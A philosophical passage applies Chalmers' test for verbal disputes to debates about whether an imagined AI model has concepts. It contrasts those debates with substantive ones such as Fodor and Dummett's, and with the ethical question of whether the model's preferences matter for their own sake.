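Suppose a strict follower of Evans and someone who uses the thinnest notion of a concept discuss the model without using the word "concept". They agree that the coffee state affects the model's answers and that the model fails with three predicates. Unless one of them makes a further claim, for example about what explains the failures, they have nothing left to dispute about the model. Fodor and Dummett, by contrast, would still disagree about whether a theory of understanding needs inner representations. Davidson's claim that grasping objective truth depends on communication can also be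 stated without the word. Similarly, biologists and creationists would still disagree about where we came from if they stopped using the word "humans", so defining it in two ways can't settle their dispute.

Some disagreements that survive the test may be impossible to settle by measurement. Suppose two people have stopped using "concept", "belief" and "thinker", and accept every fact about the imagined model. One says we ought to take its apparent preferences into account for its own sake, and the other says we owe it nothing. Chalmers allows that some disputes can't be restated in more basic terms, and suggests disputes about what we ought to do may be among them. New evidence about whether the model is conscious might change one person's mind, but only if that person already thinks consciousness matters.
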